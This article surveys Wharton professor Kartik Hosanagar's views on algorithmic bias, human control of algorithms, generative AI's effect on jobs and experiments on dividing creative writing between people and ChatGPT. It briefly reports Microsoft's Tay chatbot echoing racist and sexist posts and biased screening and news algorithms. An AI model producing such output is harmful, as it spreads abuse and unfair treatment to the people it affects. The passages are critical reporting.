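# Kartik Hosanagar on generative AI, creativity and the future of work

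## Kartik Hosanagar and the 2019 case for human control of algorithms

Kartik Hosanagar is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and an entrepreneur who has founded or co-founded three companies in online advertising and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2019 he published a book about the algorithms that recommend films, screen job applicants and score criminal defendants, arguing that the people they affect should keep some control over them. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he turned to generative AI and its effects on jobs and creative work. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content instead of only classifying or predicting.

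### Posts, companies and publications

Hosanagar holds the John C. Hower chair of technology and digital business and co-directs the Wharton Human-AI Research centre. His faculty profile, Wharton's *Kartik Hosanagar*, also lists a professorship in marketing, a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and a seat on the US Defense Department's AI advisory council. According to a 2026 speaker biography, CommerceNext's *Kartik Hosanagar*, he currently studies shopping through AI, how to design collaboration between people and AI, and how AI changes businesses.

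Hosanagar's companies have worked in the areas he comments on. He co-founded Yodle, a digital marketing platform, and developed its core technology, according to his Marketing Science Institute biography, *Kartik Hosanagar*. Web.com had bought Yodle by the time his 2019 book came out. He was running another company, Jumpcut Media, when he spoke in 2023 about AI and screenwriters. Jumpcut made AI tools for film and television. Its main product, ScriptSense, helps studios and agencies with script coverage, the summaries and assessments that executives read when they don't have time to read the script. Cinelytic, which sells studios software for evaluating scripts and forecasting revenue, announced on 11 March 2025 that it had acquired Jumpcut. SiliconANGLE's *Cinelytic acquires Jumpcut Media to expand AI-powered entertainment analytics platform* (2025) quoted Hosanagar as Jumpcut's founder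 and chief executive.

By 2026 he had also founded Bodhium Labs, which CommerceNext describes as a research lab for AI and agentic commerce. Agentic commerce is buying and selling through AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding and buying a product. His forecasts about AI shopping therefore concern a market in which he has a business.

Hosanagar's commentary is spread across several outlets. The archive of his newsletter, Hosanagar (2025), in *Creative Intelligence*, has posts from August 2024 onwards, and he added a podcast of the same name in May 2025. Guests on the podcast, Wharton Human-AI Research's *Creative Intelligence*, have included Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Some episode titles express the guest's opinion rather than Hosanagar's. "Not All Creativity Is Worth Saving", for example,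 is a line from the advertising executive David Droga. Longer interviews appear in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication. Management magazines also carry his work. The Swiss business school IMD has an author page for him, IMD's *Kartik Hosanagar*, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Kartik Hosanagar* directs readers to his appearance on the magazine's AI podcast.

### The argument of the book

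Viking published Hosanagar's *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence* in March 2019. In it, he set out to explain why algorithms behave in unpredictable or biased ways, when people should use them anyway, and how users and society can influence how algorithms affect them. He supported the technology, and told Wharton Executive Education (2019) that discarding AI now would be like Stone Age people rejecting fire because it is tricky to control.

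He begins with how much people already leave to software. In an excerpt from the book, published by ThePrint as *Netflix, Tinder, Amazon all have automated algorithms*, he writes that 80 percent of the hours people stream on Netflix, and by some estimates nearly 35 percent of Amazon's sales, originate from automated recommendations. He concludes that people have less freedom of choice than they believe. The figures support this less than they appear to, because they count where a viewing or purchase began, and a viewer who clicks on a recommended film might have found it without help. An experiment he recounts in MetaStellar's *Free Will in an Algorithmic World*, an essay that overlaps with the book, is better evidence because it had a control group, though it relied on self-reported votes. In 2012 Facebook altered its news feed so that some users saw more hard news. Of those users, 67 percent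 reported voting, compared with 64 percent of the control group, whose feed was unchanged.

Recommendations still leave the final choice to a person. Hosanagar was more concerned about what happens as people lose that choice, and in a 2019 interview with Knowledge at Wharton he asked whether society would use AI to support human decisions or let it decide by itself. The first option is usually called augmentation, in which AI helps with a task but a person still does part of it. The second is called automation, in which AI does the task in place of a person. Software that ranks job applications for a recruiter to read augments the recruiter's work. If it sends the rejection letters without anyone checking, it has automated that part of the job.

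Hosanagar argues that such software does things its makers never intended because engineers have changed how they build it. In a blog post about page 99 of the book, Hosanagar (2019) uses medical diagnosis as an example. Engineers can interview doctors and write their rules into a program, such as that a fever lasting more than a week points towards a bacterial infection. Researchers tried this in the 1980s, and the results fell short of human experts. Engineers can instead give an algorithm the test reports and doctors' diagnoses of more than 100,000 patients and let it find which markers go with which disease. This works far better, but nobody can be sure in advance which patterns the program will find.

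He calls the trade-off the "predictability-resilience paradox". Systems that follow explicit rules are predictable but break down in cases their rules don't cover. Systems that learn from messy real-world data cope better with new cases but also surprise their makers. In *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable*, an extract published by Founding Fuel, he illustrates this with the 2016 match at the board game Go between the champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program that had learned from some 30 million expert moves and from millions of games against itself. One commentator thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. Its developers had not programmed the move and could not explain it. Hosanagar argues that this opacity matters much more in medical or hiring decisions than in Go.

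The book compares the sources of an algorithm's behaviour to nature and nurture. An algorithm's nature is the code that engineers write, and its nurture is the data it learns from. As machine learning spreads, nurture accounts for more of the behaviour. Hosanagar opens with two Microsoft chatbots. Xiaoice, which plays a teenage girl, had about 40 million followers in China. Tay, a similar bot in English, began posting racist and sexist messages within an hour of its launch on Twitter, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. He attributes the difference mostly to data, since many users set out to provoke Tay and it echoed them, and partly to code, because engineers could have barred certain subjects. The two bots also differed in language, country and platform, so the comparison illustrates his idea but doesn't prove it.

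Hosanagar gives two causes of bias in algorithms. The first is the data they learn from. If a company used to pass over women, a résumé-screening program trained on its records of past applicants, hires and promotions will tend to do the same. Amazon found this pattern in a tool of its own, although nobody had programmed the bias in, and did not put the tool into use. The second cause is that engineers tend to check one or two measures, usually accuracy, and leave fairness unexamined. He uses Facebook as an example of what limited testing can miss. After accusations that its human editors favoured left-leaning stories, the company handed its list of trending news to an algorithm and tested that algorithm for political bias. It found none, but it had not tested for false stories, and the algorithm circulated them.

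His own research on recommendation systems gave a similar result. Hosanagar compared designs and found that "people who bought this also bought" systems tend to recommend what is already popular, while a system like that of the music service Pandora, which matches songs on more than 150 musical attributes, is better at finding little-known work. The common view at the time was that all recommendation systems helped people discover obscure songs and books.

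Even so, he told Knowledge at Wharton that algorithms are on average less biased than people and that their biases should be easier to fix in the long run. He worried about scale, because a prejudiced judge may affect two or three hundred people, whereas a flawed algorithm used in every courtroom can affect millions.

### Distrust and the value of control

Besides the danger that people rely on algorithms without noticing, Hosanagar described the opposite failure, in which people drop a good algorithm too soon. The main evidence came from his university colleagues Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In *Algorithm Aversion*, they had people choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm at work became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made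 the same mistake. This aversion leads to worse forecasts, since the algorithm is more accurate. In an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer, *In new book, Wharton prof shows how Facebook, Amazon, and Netflix algorithms* (2019), Hosanagar drew the lesson that firms should hold an algorithm to a higher standard than a person before they release it.

Hosanagar's other remedy is to give users control. He observed that Netflix and Amazon often make poor recommendations, but people don't mind much because they can ignore them. When a system acts on its own, people stop using it after one mistake. Later work by the same three researchers supports him. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* reports that decision-makers are more likely to use a model when they have some control over it. Participants in those experiments also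 made better forecasts as a result. They wanted some say over the forecast, but how much they could change it hardly mattered, and a very small adjustment was enough.

This last result is awkward for Hosanagar. He wants to keep people involved because they then trust the system more and are more likely to catch its errors. The experiments support the claim about trust, but they also suggest that a firm could win that trust by giving users so little control that they could correct almost nothing. His argument that people would catch more errors is plausible, but he offers no comparable experiment to support it.

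### The algorithmic bill of rights

The book ends with a proposal for protections owed to people whom algorithmic decisions affect. Hosanagar modelled it on the US Bill of Rights, which protected citizens against a powerful new federal government; in his version the power to guard against is that of technology companies. He set out four pillars in a 2019 post for a network of the Indian diaspora, Indiaspora's *The Ethics of AI and Automated Decisions*:

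- Data and algorithm transparency: people should have a right to "a description of the data used to train algorithms", with details of how the data came to be collected, and a right to an explanation of which factors the algorithm considers and how it weights them.
- User control: "Some level of user control over the way algorithms work."
- Audit: people should be able to count on a review of each algorithm by an audit team before a firm puts it to use, including stress tests for failures and checks on bias, privacy and adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to fool the system).
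- User responsibility: "the responsibility of being aware of the unanticipated consequences of automated decision-making".

His list varied slightly between outlets. Speaking to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he split transparency into two pillars, one for the data and one for the decision, and left out audits. In VentureBeat's *How to control algorithms that want to run your life*, an interview from the day of publication, he presented audits as a further measure he had been pushing for, but only in socially important fields.

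The Indiaspora post illustrates the control provision with a passenger in a self-driving car, who should be able to intervene when dissatisfied with the car's choices. Hosanagar asked for much less in TechTarget's *How to address the hidden risks of algorithmic decision making*, where he described control as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in, or must approve, what an AI system does. His example there was the Facebook button that lets a user report a false story to the company's moderators. The user must then wait for a response and can't overrule the system immediately, as the passenger can. Both examples count as "some level" of control, so a company could meet the provision with a reporting button alone.

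User control also fails to protect people who are scored by an algorithm but don't use it, as one of Hosanagar's own cases shows. His 2019 essay *AI Assistants or Digital Despots?* describes how, while looking for a babysitter, he came across Predictim, a start-up that scored sitters for risk from their social media posts. The parents were the users, so user control would not have helped a sitter who lost a job over a low score. She would have needed an explanation and a way to contest the score, and Hosanagar points out that tools like Predictim offered no explanations. People in her position depend mostly on the transparency and audit provisions.

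He was cautious about enforcement. He wanted the large technology companies to adopt the principles formally and publish audit reports, and he suggested an independent Algorithmic Safety Board, comparable to the Federal Reserve, to guide lawmakers. He opposed Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break the companies up, and warned in Wharton's *Humans in Control* that very strict regulation could leave the United States behind China. CommerceNext credits the book with influencing the White House's later AI Bill of Rights, but it does so in a speaker biography and offers no evidence.

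### From prediction to generation

Most of the systems in the book sort or predict, for example by ranking search results, estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, or picking out applicants. In a 2023 interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Artificial Intelligence is Here*, Hosanagar explained how generative AI grew out of them. In his account, a predictive system learns how its data is laid out. Among all possible images, those in one region, with certain colours and a certain eye shape, show Bob, and those in another region show Lisa. A system that predicts well enough can also create. If it can predict the next word of a text, it can add that word, predict the one after, and continue until it has written a sentence, an essay or a novel. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text in this way and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Since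 these models also learn from data, the 2019 account of bias still applies to them, though the bias can be harder to see. Hosanagar's example is a request for a picture of a child studying astronomy. If a hundred such pictures all show boys, the model plainly has a problem, but a user who asks for one picture and gets a boy cannot tell whether the model is biased.

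## Whether AI will replace workers and creators

Hosanagar expected generative AI to reach the office and creative work that earlier automation had mostly left alone. In 2023 he thought people could protect themselves by learning to use it. By mid-2025 he was giving much of his podcast's time to guests who thought individual effort would not be enough, because firms would reorganise the work.

### From retraining workers to redesigning work

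In his first, mild forecast of 2023, Hosanagar wrote that AI would probably raise everyone's productivity and might help low-skilled workers most. The forecast appeared in *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (Captain, 2023), a Wall Street Journal collection of expert predictions. He cited a Microsoft experiment in which AI cut software developers' average task time by 55 percent, with larger gains for those with less programming experience. In his own experiment, still running at the time, MBA students wrote business reports more productively with ChatGPT and enjoyed the work more.

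He was blunter in the 2023 interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He compared AI to a bullet train that would run over anyone who stood on the track expecting it to stop, and said the only option was to board it and help decide where it went. He predicted a productivity boost "like we've never seen before in the history of humanity", which would let people hand their "grunt work" to AI and keep the creative part. But he warned that people who failed to build skills in creativity, empathy, teamwork and leadership would see their jobs disappear, and he named consulting and software development among the fields at risk. He gave no date or figure, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

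On 30 November 2024, Hosanagar published the essay "Economic Impact of AI: Labor". The summary line in his newsletter lists augmentation, automation and entrepreneurship as the ways AI will reshape the workforce. The first two go back to his 2019 book. Entrepreneurship is new, although in 2023 he had already described how Jumpcut's head of product, who was not a programmer, used ChatGPT to build a demo of a script-summary tool while the company's engineers were busy. A person who can do that needs fewer colleagues to start a business. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution podcast, the economist Liya Palagashvili presented evidence that AI has helped spur the growth of one-person businesses in the United States since 2024. This growth is good for workers only if the owners chose to work alone and earn a living from it, and the number of businesses does not show whether either is true.

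The June 2025 podcast episode on reskilling was gloomier. The guests were Keith Ferrazzi, who writes about leadership, and Gautam Tambay, who runs the training company Springboard. Wharton's *Reinventing Work in the Age of AI*, a summary of the episode, predicts that AI will displace millions of workers, including well-paid knowledge workers, and that many will not reskill in time. It does not attribute that forecast to any one speaker. Ferrazzi pointed out that Pittsburgh's steelworkers never retrained to work on autonomous vehicles, and Tambay called for a universal basic income and free training. Hosanagar made the narrower points that enthusiastic employees spread AI use inside a firm, and that designers should give AI systems human-centred goals as well as efficiency targets.

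Nine days later he took on the saying that AI won't take your job but someone using AI will, in an episode titled "The Most Quoted Line in the Future-of-Work Playbook is Misleading You". The argument came from his guest, the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary, who also makes it in his essay *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*. When word processors arrived, typists assumed that they had to master the new machine before other typists did. But their jobs existed because retyping a document was expensive. Once editing became easy, everyone typed for themselves, and being the best typist with a word processor no longer paid.

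Hosanagar's bullet-train advice had been close to the saying he now called misleading, since boarding the train meant getting very good at using AI. The headline is therefore a real but partial revision of his view. Wharton's *AI Is Reshaping the Architecture of Work* quotes him only as saying that, as a professor, he has moved from transferring knowledge to curation, motivation and inspiration, which AI can't yet do well. That still describes how one worker adapts. He came closer to Choudary on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 506*, where he said of mass replacement that "we shape that outcome" and called for more deliberate design of systems that combine people and AI, though most workers' employers design those systems for them.

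Choudary's essay also casts doubt on the hopeful forecast of May 2023, in which Hosanagar presented a narrower gap between weak and strong workers as a benefit. Choudary argues that when a tool lifts average workers to the level of experts, employers stop paying extra for expertise, so people keep their jobs but lose that extra pay.

### The Hollywood case

Hosanagar knew this problem first-hand, because Jumpcut was selling AI tools to film studios while Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI. He told Knowledge at Wharton that most scripts go unread. Executives receive too many, so they read the ones from people they know. A tool that summarises every script in the industry's vocabulary could give an unknown writer a better chance. If nobody would have read those scripts anyway, the tool does work that nobody was doing. But studios also pay people to write script coverage, and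 the tool competes with them for that work.

Hosanagar proposed that writers use AI as a "brainstorming buddy". Writers get stuck, and a producer can wait months or even years for a draft. A writer who can bounce ideas off AI finishes the draft sooner. Hosanagar added that ChatGPT could not yet write a great script.

Hosanagar then conceded the strikers' main point. Writers were right to fear that by working with AI they would keep training it, until one day it was good enough for some executive to ask, "Why deal with humans?" He advised them to reskill and get really good at using AI, but this does not answer their fear. If using AI trains their replacement, using it more does not make them safer, and an executive still decides whether to replace them.

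Three years later, the evidence on creators is mixed. *Post-ChatGPT*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University, examined US data on artists from 2017 to 2024 and found little sign that ChatGPT's arrival hurt their employment or wages. Artists were more likely than other workers to use AI to automate some tasks, and those who adopted it earned slightly more, though that estimate was imprecise. The category includes dancers and orchestral players, whom a language model can't replace, so the average could hide losses among writers and illustrators. Freelancers have done worse. Research cited in Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that demand for easily substituted freelance skills, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20 to 50 percent.

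### Two factual claims from 2023

In the same interview, Hosanagar supported his forecasts with a study by his colleague Daniel Rock. He said that 50 percent of jobs had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and that 20 percent had more than half exposed. The study, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), used human raters and GPT-4 to judge how well the models' abilities matched the work in each occupation. It puts the first figure at around 80 percent of US workers and the second at about 19 percent. Hosanagar was therefore close on the second figure but badly understated the first.

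Neither number is a forecast of job losses. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast has an exposed task but may gain clients as a result. Eloundou and colleagues also do not predict when firms will adopt the technology. The estimates depend heavily on what one counts. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites an estimate that more than 46 percent of workers have over half their tasks exposed when software likely to be built around the models is included.

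Hosanagar's other claim matters more for whether people keep their jobs. He said that several dozen studies, some of them on creative work such as writing poems, showed that "human plus AI today beats both human alone and AI alone". *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, roughly the evidence that existed when he spoke. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

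So half of the claim holds, since AI helped people, but on average the combination did not beat the better of the two alone. Hosanagar was thinking largely of creative work, where the results fit his claim better. In tasks that involved making something, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), although with only 34 results Vaccaro and colleagues could not rule out zero effect. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options.

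How well people and AI did together depended mostly on which was stronger alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent and people only 55 percent, and together they scored 69 percent, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule it at the wrong times.

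Most of those experiments used older AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for only generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and its findings are almost the same. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small and possibly unusual subset. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This pattern could have other causes, but it fits the results of Hosanagar's own writing experiment.

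These averages weaken the argument that jobs will survive because "human plus AI" does better than AI alone. If the 2024 pattern holds, then as AI improves, adding a person will make the result worse on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews. An employer might still keep a person on those tasks for legal, ethical or safety reasons, but not to improve performance.

### Wide displacement or slow change

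Tawil sorts the wider debate into camps and sets out the best case for each. Those who expect wide displacement point to the speed of recent progress. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. One objection is that earlier machines also destroyed jobs and people found others. Amodei answers that those machines took decades to improve, affected particular industries and left people related work, such as loading or operating the machine. AI is improving within years and affects junior staff in many fields at once, so a displaced paralegal who looks for work in accounting or customer service may find AI replacing junior staff there too.

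Those who expect slow change doubt that good test results will quickly change workplaces. A model that is right 99 percent of the time may still need someone to check all of its work, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Firms also have to rebuild procedures, data systems and lines of responsibility around the technology, and factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. An AI project studied by Wharton's Peter Cappelli shows what the early stages can look like. It cut total costs by an estimated 15 percent without significant labour cuts, Fortune (2026) reported, and staff spent more of their time on exceptions.

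Hosanagar sides with the first camp on speed. He says that people fail to grasp exponential change, and recalls being told in the early days of the internet that nobody would buy clothes online. But the comparison also supports the other side, because shops had decades to adjust. Knowledge at Wharton notes in its article on the interview that online shopping took 30 years to grow from nothing to 23 percent of global retail.

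### Whether AI keeps needing a human partner

Hosanagar's hopeful forecasts assume that a person stays in the process and does the creative part, but his remark about the film executive assumes that the person may eventually be removed. Test results from March 2026 give some support to both. On a set of professional tasks that took people an average of seven hours, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time, Tawil reports. On freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system met the human standard in about 4 percent of cases. AI companies have released stronger models since, so these figures, especially the second, may be out of date.

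Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, expects that people will still be needed. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who could leave the modelling to AI but may still want an analyst who can explain the assumptions and argue about the investment. Most jobs combine tasks in this way, so it is hard to separate one from the rest.

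Freelance work is often a single task that a firm has already separated from its other work, and firms have replaced it fastest. Stevens, who works at the expense-management company Ramp, tracked spending by firms that bought work on online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. At the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from marketplace spending was accompanied by only three cents of extra spending on AI.

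Stevens reads that ratio as a cost saving of more than 95 percent. That may be too high, because the data exclude the engineers a firm hires to run its AI, and a firm that used a lot of freelance work in early 2022 might have needed less by 2025 anyway. Still, the shift is large, and it fits the idea that workers are safest when their tasks are hard to separate.

### Whether demand grows as costs fall

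AI can reduce the labour in each unit of work without reducing employment, because cheaper work can sell in larger quantities. Suppose AI halves the labour in a legal contract and the price halves too. If clients then buy twice as many contracts, the same number of lawyers stay busy. If they buy only 50% more, a quarter of the jobs go. Economists call the responsiveness of sales to price the elasticity of demand. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026), an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, argues that whether exposure to AI helps or hurts a worker depends on this elasticity and on how many different tasks the job contains. On that reasoning, the essay rates trucking and warehousing as a greater concern than most people do.

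Some good precedents support the optimists. Tawil notes that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23 percent, as they used the machines to make new products. But a firm can grow by taking business from rivals that shrink, so the figure is weaker evidence about employment across an industry. Jones's worst case is mediocre AI, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation helps workers only when it vastly outperforms them. With supermarket self-checkout, for example, one attendant can watch four machines that replaced four cashiers, but groceries get hardly any cheaper and people don't buy more of them.

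Demand probably varies a good deal between occupations. The economist David Autor thinks people's appetite for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless, so cheaper code could keep programmers busy. But according to Tawil, even many of those who expect slow change accept that customer service jobs will probably decline significantly within fifteen years. Tawil also finds it unclear whether firms would go to court twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

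If costs are falling widely, national productivity figures should eventually show it. Tawil reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman argue that AI has begun to affect those figures. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, sees no support in theory or data for forecasts that generative AI will soon bring extraordinary gains. The boost Hosanagar predicted in 2023 has appeared in experiments on single tasks, but economists still disagree about how much of it will reach the wider economy.

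### Whether displaced workers can retrain

In his 2023 warning, Hosanagar offered workers reskilling as a way out, but retraining has a poor record. Tawil cites research on a major US programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught went out of date. Courses in non-technical subjects such as sales and service probably don't raise wages, while the technical occupations that training does help people enter are among the most exposed to AI. The skills Hosanagar lists as safe, including empathy, teamwork and leadership, are almost entirely non-technical. Taking a sales course is different from learning to lead a team, so the research does not refute his list, but it gives little reason to think that displaced workers could train for those skills and get paid for them.

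According to research that Tawil cites, telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the 1930s and factory workers who lost theirs to Chinese competition struggled to find new work and ended up with worse lives.

Some firms already attribute job cuts to AI. AI Frontiers reports that in early 2026 the payments company Block said it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools. Such announcements are hard to interpret, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. Optimists expect much of the money that AI saves to go to construction, hospitality and personal services, and to create jobs there. Those jobs would do little for a laid-off graphic designer who lacks the skills they require, such as electrical wiring.

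Layoff announcements also leave out the people whom firms never hire. Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment among older workers held steady. Chandar (2025), a co-author of that research, describes it in *AI and Labor Markets* as early evidence and stresses how uncertain the outlook is. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, warn that exposed occupations also differ in other ways, such as how much firms over-hired for them during the pandemic. If the finding holds, it is hard to reconcile with Hosanagar's expectation in May 2023 that AI would help the least skilled most. Beginners may gain the most from AI and still lose their jobs because it lets senior colleagues do without them.

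Tawil suggests trying wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. It raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and unlike a training course, it does not require anyone to guess which skills AI will not replace.

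## Experiments on how people and AI should divide creative work

Hosanagar wants people to keep the creative part of their work, but he has changed his mind about which part that is. In an August article for the business school IMD, Hosanagar (2024) called AI a "copilot" and assigned it brainstorming and idea sourcing, which he considered part of the laborious, operational side of film and publishing. People would interpret the material and make the imaginative choices. He acknowledged that AI might one day do most creative work, but rejected that arrangement because people have an innate need to create.

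By 2026 Hosanagar was advising managers to have people come up with ideas before bringing in AI. He gave this advice with Anil Doshi, Oliver Hauser and Léonard Boussioux in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on four of their own experiments. When AI supplies the ideas, different people's work becomes measurably more alike, and their argument rests more on this effect than on the need to create.

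### The Hosanagar and Ahn experiment

The main evidence for human-first ideation is a classroom experiment. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. They split the writing into four steps (finding an idea, outlining, drafting and editing) and randomly assigned each student to one of three collaboration designs, the rules that say which steps the person does and which the AI does:

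- Human Confirmation: ChatGPT did all four steps. The student could approve its work or ask it to try again, but the instructions forbade students to offer ideas of their own.
- Human Creativity: the student found the idea and wrote the outline without AI. ChatGPT then drafted and edited, and the student could only approve or ask for another attempt.
- Copilot: the student and ChatGPT worked together on every step.

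Students took 36.2 percent less time on the second day, mainly because drafting time fell by 68.6 percent. Editing took longer in all three groups. Some of the saving may come from practice, since everyone wrote the story without AI first. The students also reported their own times. The more useful finding for a manager is that all three designs took about equally long, so letting people find and outline the story added no time.

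Four raters, who did not know the writer or the design, scored each story from 1 to 7. On the second day, Human Confirmation stories scored 0.34 points lower than Human Creativity stories and 0.32 lower than Copilot stories, after adjustment for the students' experience and ability. Each gap is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. The version in PNAS Nexus instead compares how much each student's score changed between the two days, which removes lasting differences between writers. By that measure, Human Confirmation did 0.43 points worse than Copilot and 0.27 worse than Human Creativity, but the second gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The Copilot group had written slightly weaker stories on the first day, so its improvement looks larger. The evidence is therefore firmer for the comparison with Copilot, in which AI helped find the ideas.

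Human Confirmation was also the least satisfying way to work. Students in that group rated their satisfaction 0.68 points lower than the Human Creativity group and 0.58 points lower than the Copilot group. Their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 without AI to 4.31 with it. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". This was partly a direct result of the rules, because anyone who isn't allowed to suggest ideas will find the process inflexible. But Hosanagar and Ahn expect the satisfaction gap to last longer than the quality gap, because better AI can write better stories but won't remove people's wish to shape what they make.

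### How much variety each design preserved

Quality ratings cannot detect a loss of collective diversity, which is how much a group's works differ from one another, because a rater who enjoys a story doesn't know how many other students submitted a similar one. To measure diversity, Hosanagar and Ahn turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and calculated how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. They also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, label each story with one or more of nine genres, and compared the genre mixes in the same way. Higher figures mean the stories were more alike.

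| Design | Story similarity | Rise over no AI | Genre similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | 0.647 | – | 0.532 |
| Human Creativity | 0.710 | 0.063 | 0.533 |
| Copilot | 0.743 | 0.096 | 0.527 |
| Human Confirmation | 0.779 | 0.132 | 0.592 |

Having ChatGPT do the whole job raised story similarity by 0.132. Human-led ideation cut that increase by 52 percent, to 0.063, and Copilot cut it by 27 percent.

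The article's full text, available in the magazine's regional edition, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the diversity under human-led ideation as "approaching the variety seen in fully human work". That is fair for genre diversity, which barely changed, but too generous for story similarity, which still rose by nearly half as much as in the condition with the largest rise. Sorting stories into nine genres is also a coarse measure of diversity, since two fantasy stories can be very different.

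Some of the remaining similarity may lie in the prose, since ChatGPT drafted every Human Creativity story. A preregistered experiment on metaphors supports this possibility. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared people who received AI suggestions for a metaphor with people who wrote their own and used AI only to help explain it. The first group's metaphors were more alike than those of people without AI, but the second group's were not measurably more alike. When the comparison included the explanations, both groups' texts were more alike than those of people without AI. AI wording can thus make texts converge even when the ideas are people's own. If that happened with the stories, the 0.063 overstates the loss under Human Creativity for a publisher worried about repetitive plots, but not for one worried about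 a uniform style.

The comparison with no AI is also the weakest in the table, because Hosanagar and Ahn randomised students between the three AI designs but had everyone write without AI on the first day. Students may have used a personal experience for their first story and needed something else for the second, which could have changed how alike the stories were even without ChatGPT. This makes the "about half" figure uncertain but does not affect the ranking of the three AI designs.

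### Whether the early steps are the important ones

Human Creativity, in which people led the ideation, and Copilot did about equally well on overall quality and satisfaction. Hosanagar and Ahn therefore write that keeping meaningful creative control may matter more than whether people have it early or throughout. The clearest advantages of Human Creativity over Copilot were that its stories were less alike and, by 0.23 points, more coherent. The experiment did not include the design that would test timing most directly, in which AI comes up with the idea and a person drafts and edits.

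The separate quality scores also cast doubt on the idea that people's main contribution is originality. Originality hardly differed between the groups, although the Human Confirmation stories should have lost most on that measure if the idea were right. The Human Creativity stories scored 0.30 points higher than the Human Confirmation stories for interest and 0.46 higher for coherence. Students who had planned a story themselves may have given ChatGPT a better outline to follow. The similar originality scores don't contradict the diversity result, since a plot can seem original to someone who reads it once even if ChatGPT has offered it to many students.

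In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied short stories produced in a relay, in which one contributor planned the story, the next drafted it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. In some relays people took every role, in some GPT-4 Turbo did, and in the rest people took one role while AI took the others. The experiment used 333 writers and 427 story versions. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories, so a higher score means more variety.

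All-human relays scored 0.53 and all-AI relays 0.19. When a person did the planning, the final stories scored 0.36, which closed about half of the gap. Human-led ideation closed a similar share in Hosanagar's experiment. Stories scored 0.40 when people revised them, but only 0.28 when a person drafted from an AI plan. When people only reviewed, the score was 0.21, which was statistically indistinguishable from AI alone.

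The reviewing result supports Hosanagar's warning against reducing people to approvers. The revising result complicates his advice to have people go first, because people who made the last changes restored at least as much variety as people who made the plan. However, the revisers acted twice in each relay and the planners only once. Revised stories also had the lowest average creativity rating of the mixed relays, 4.54 out of 7, although the differences between those relays were not significant.

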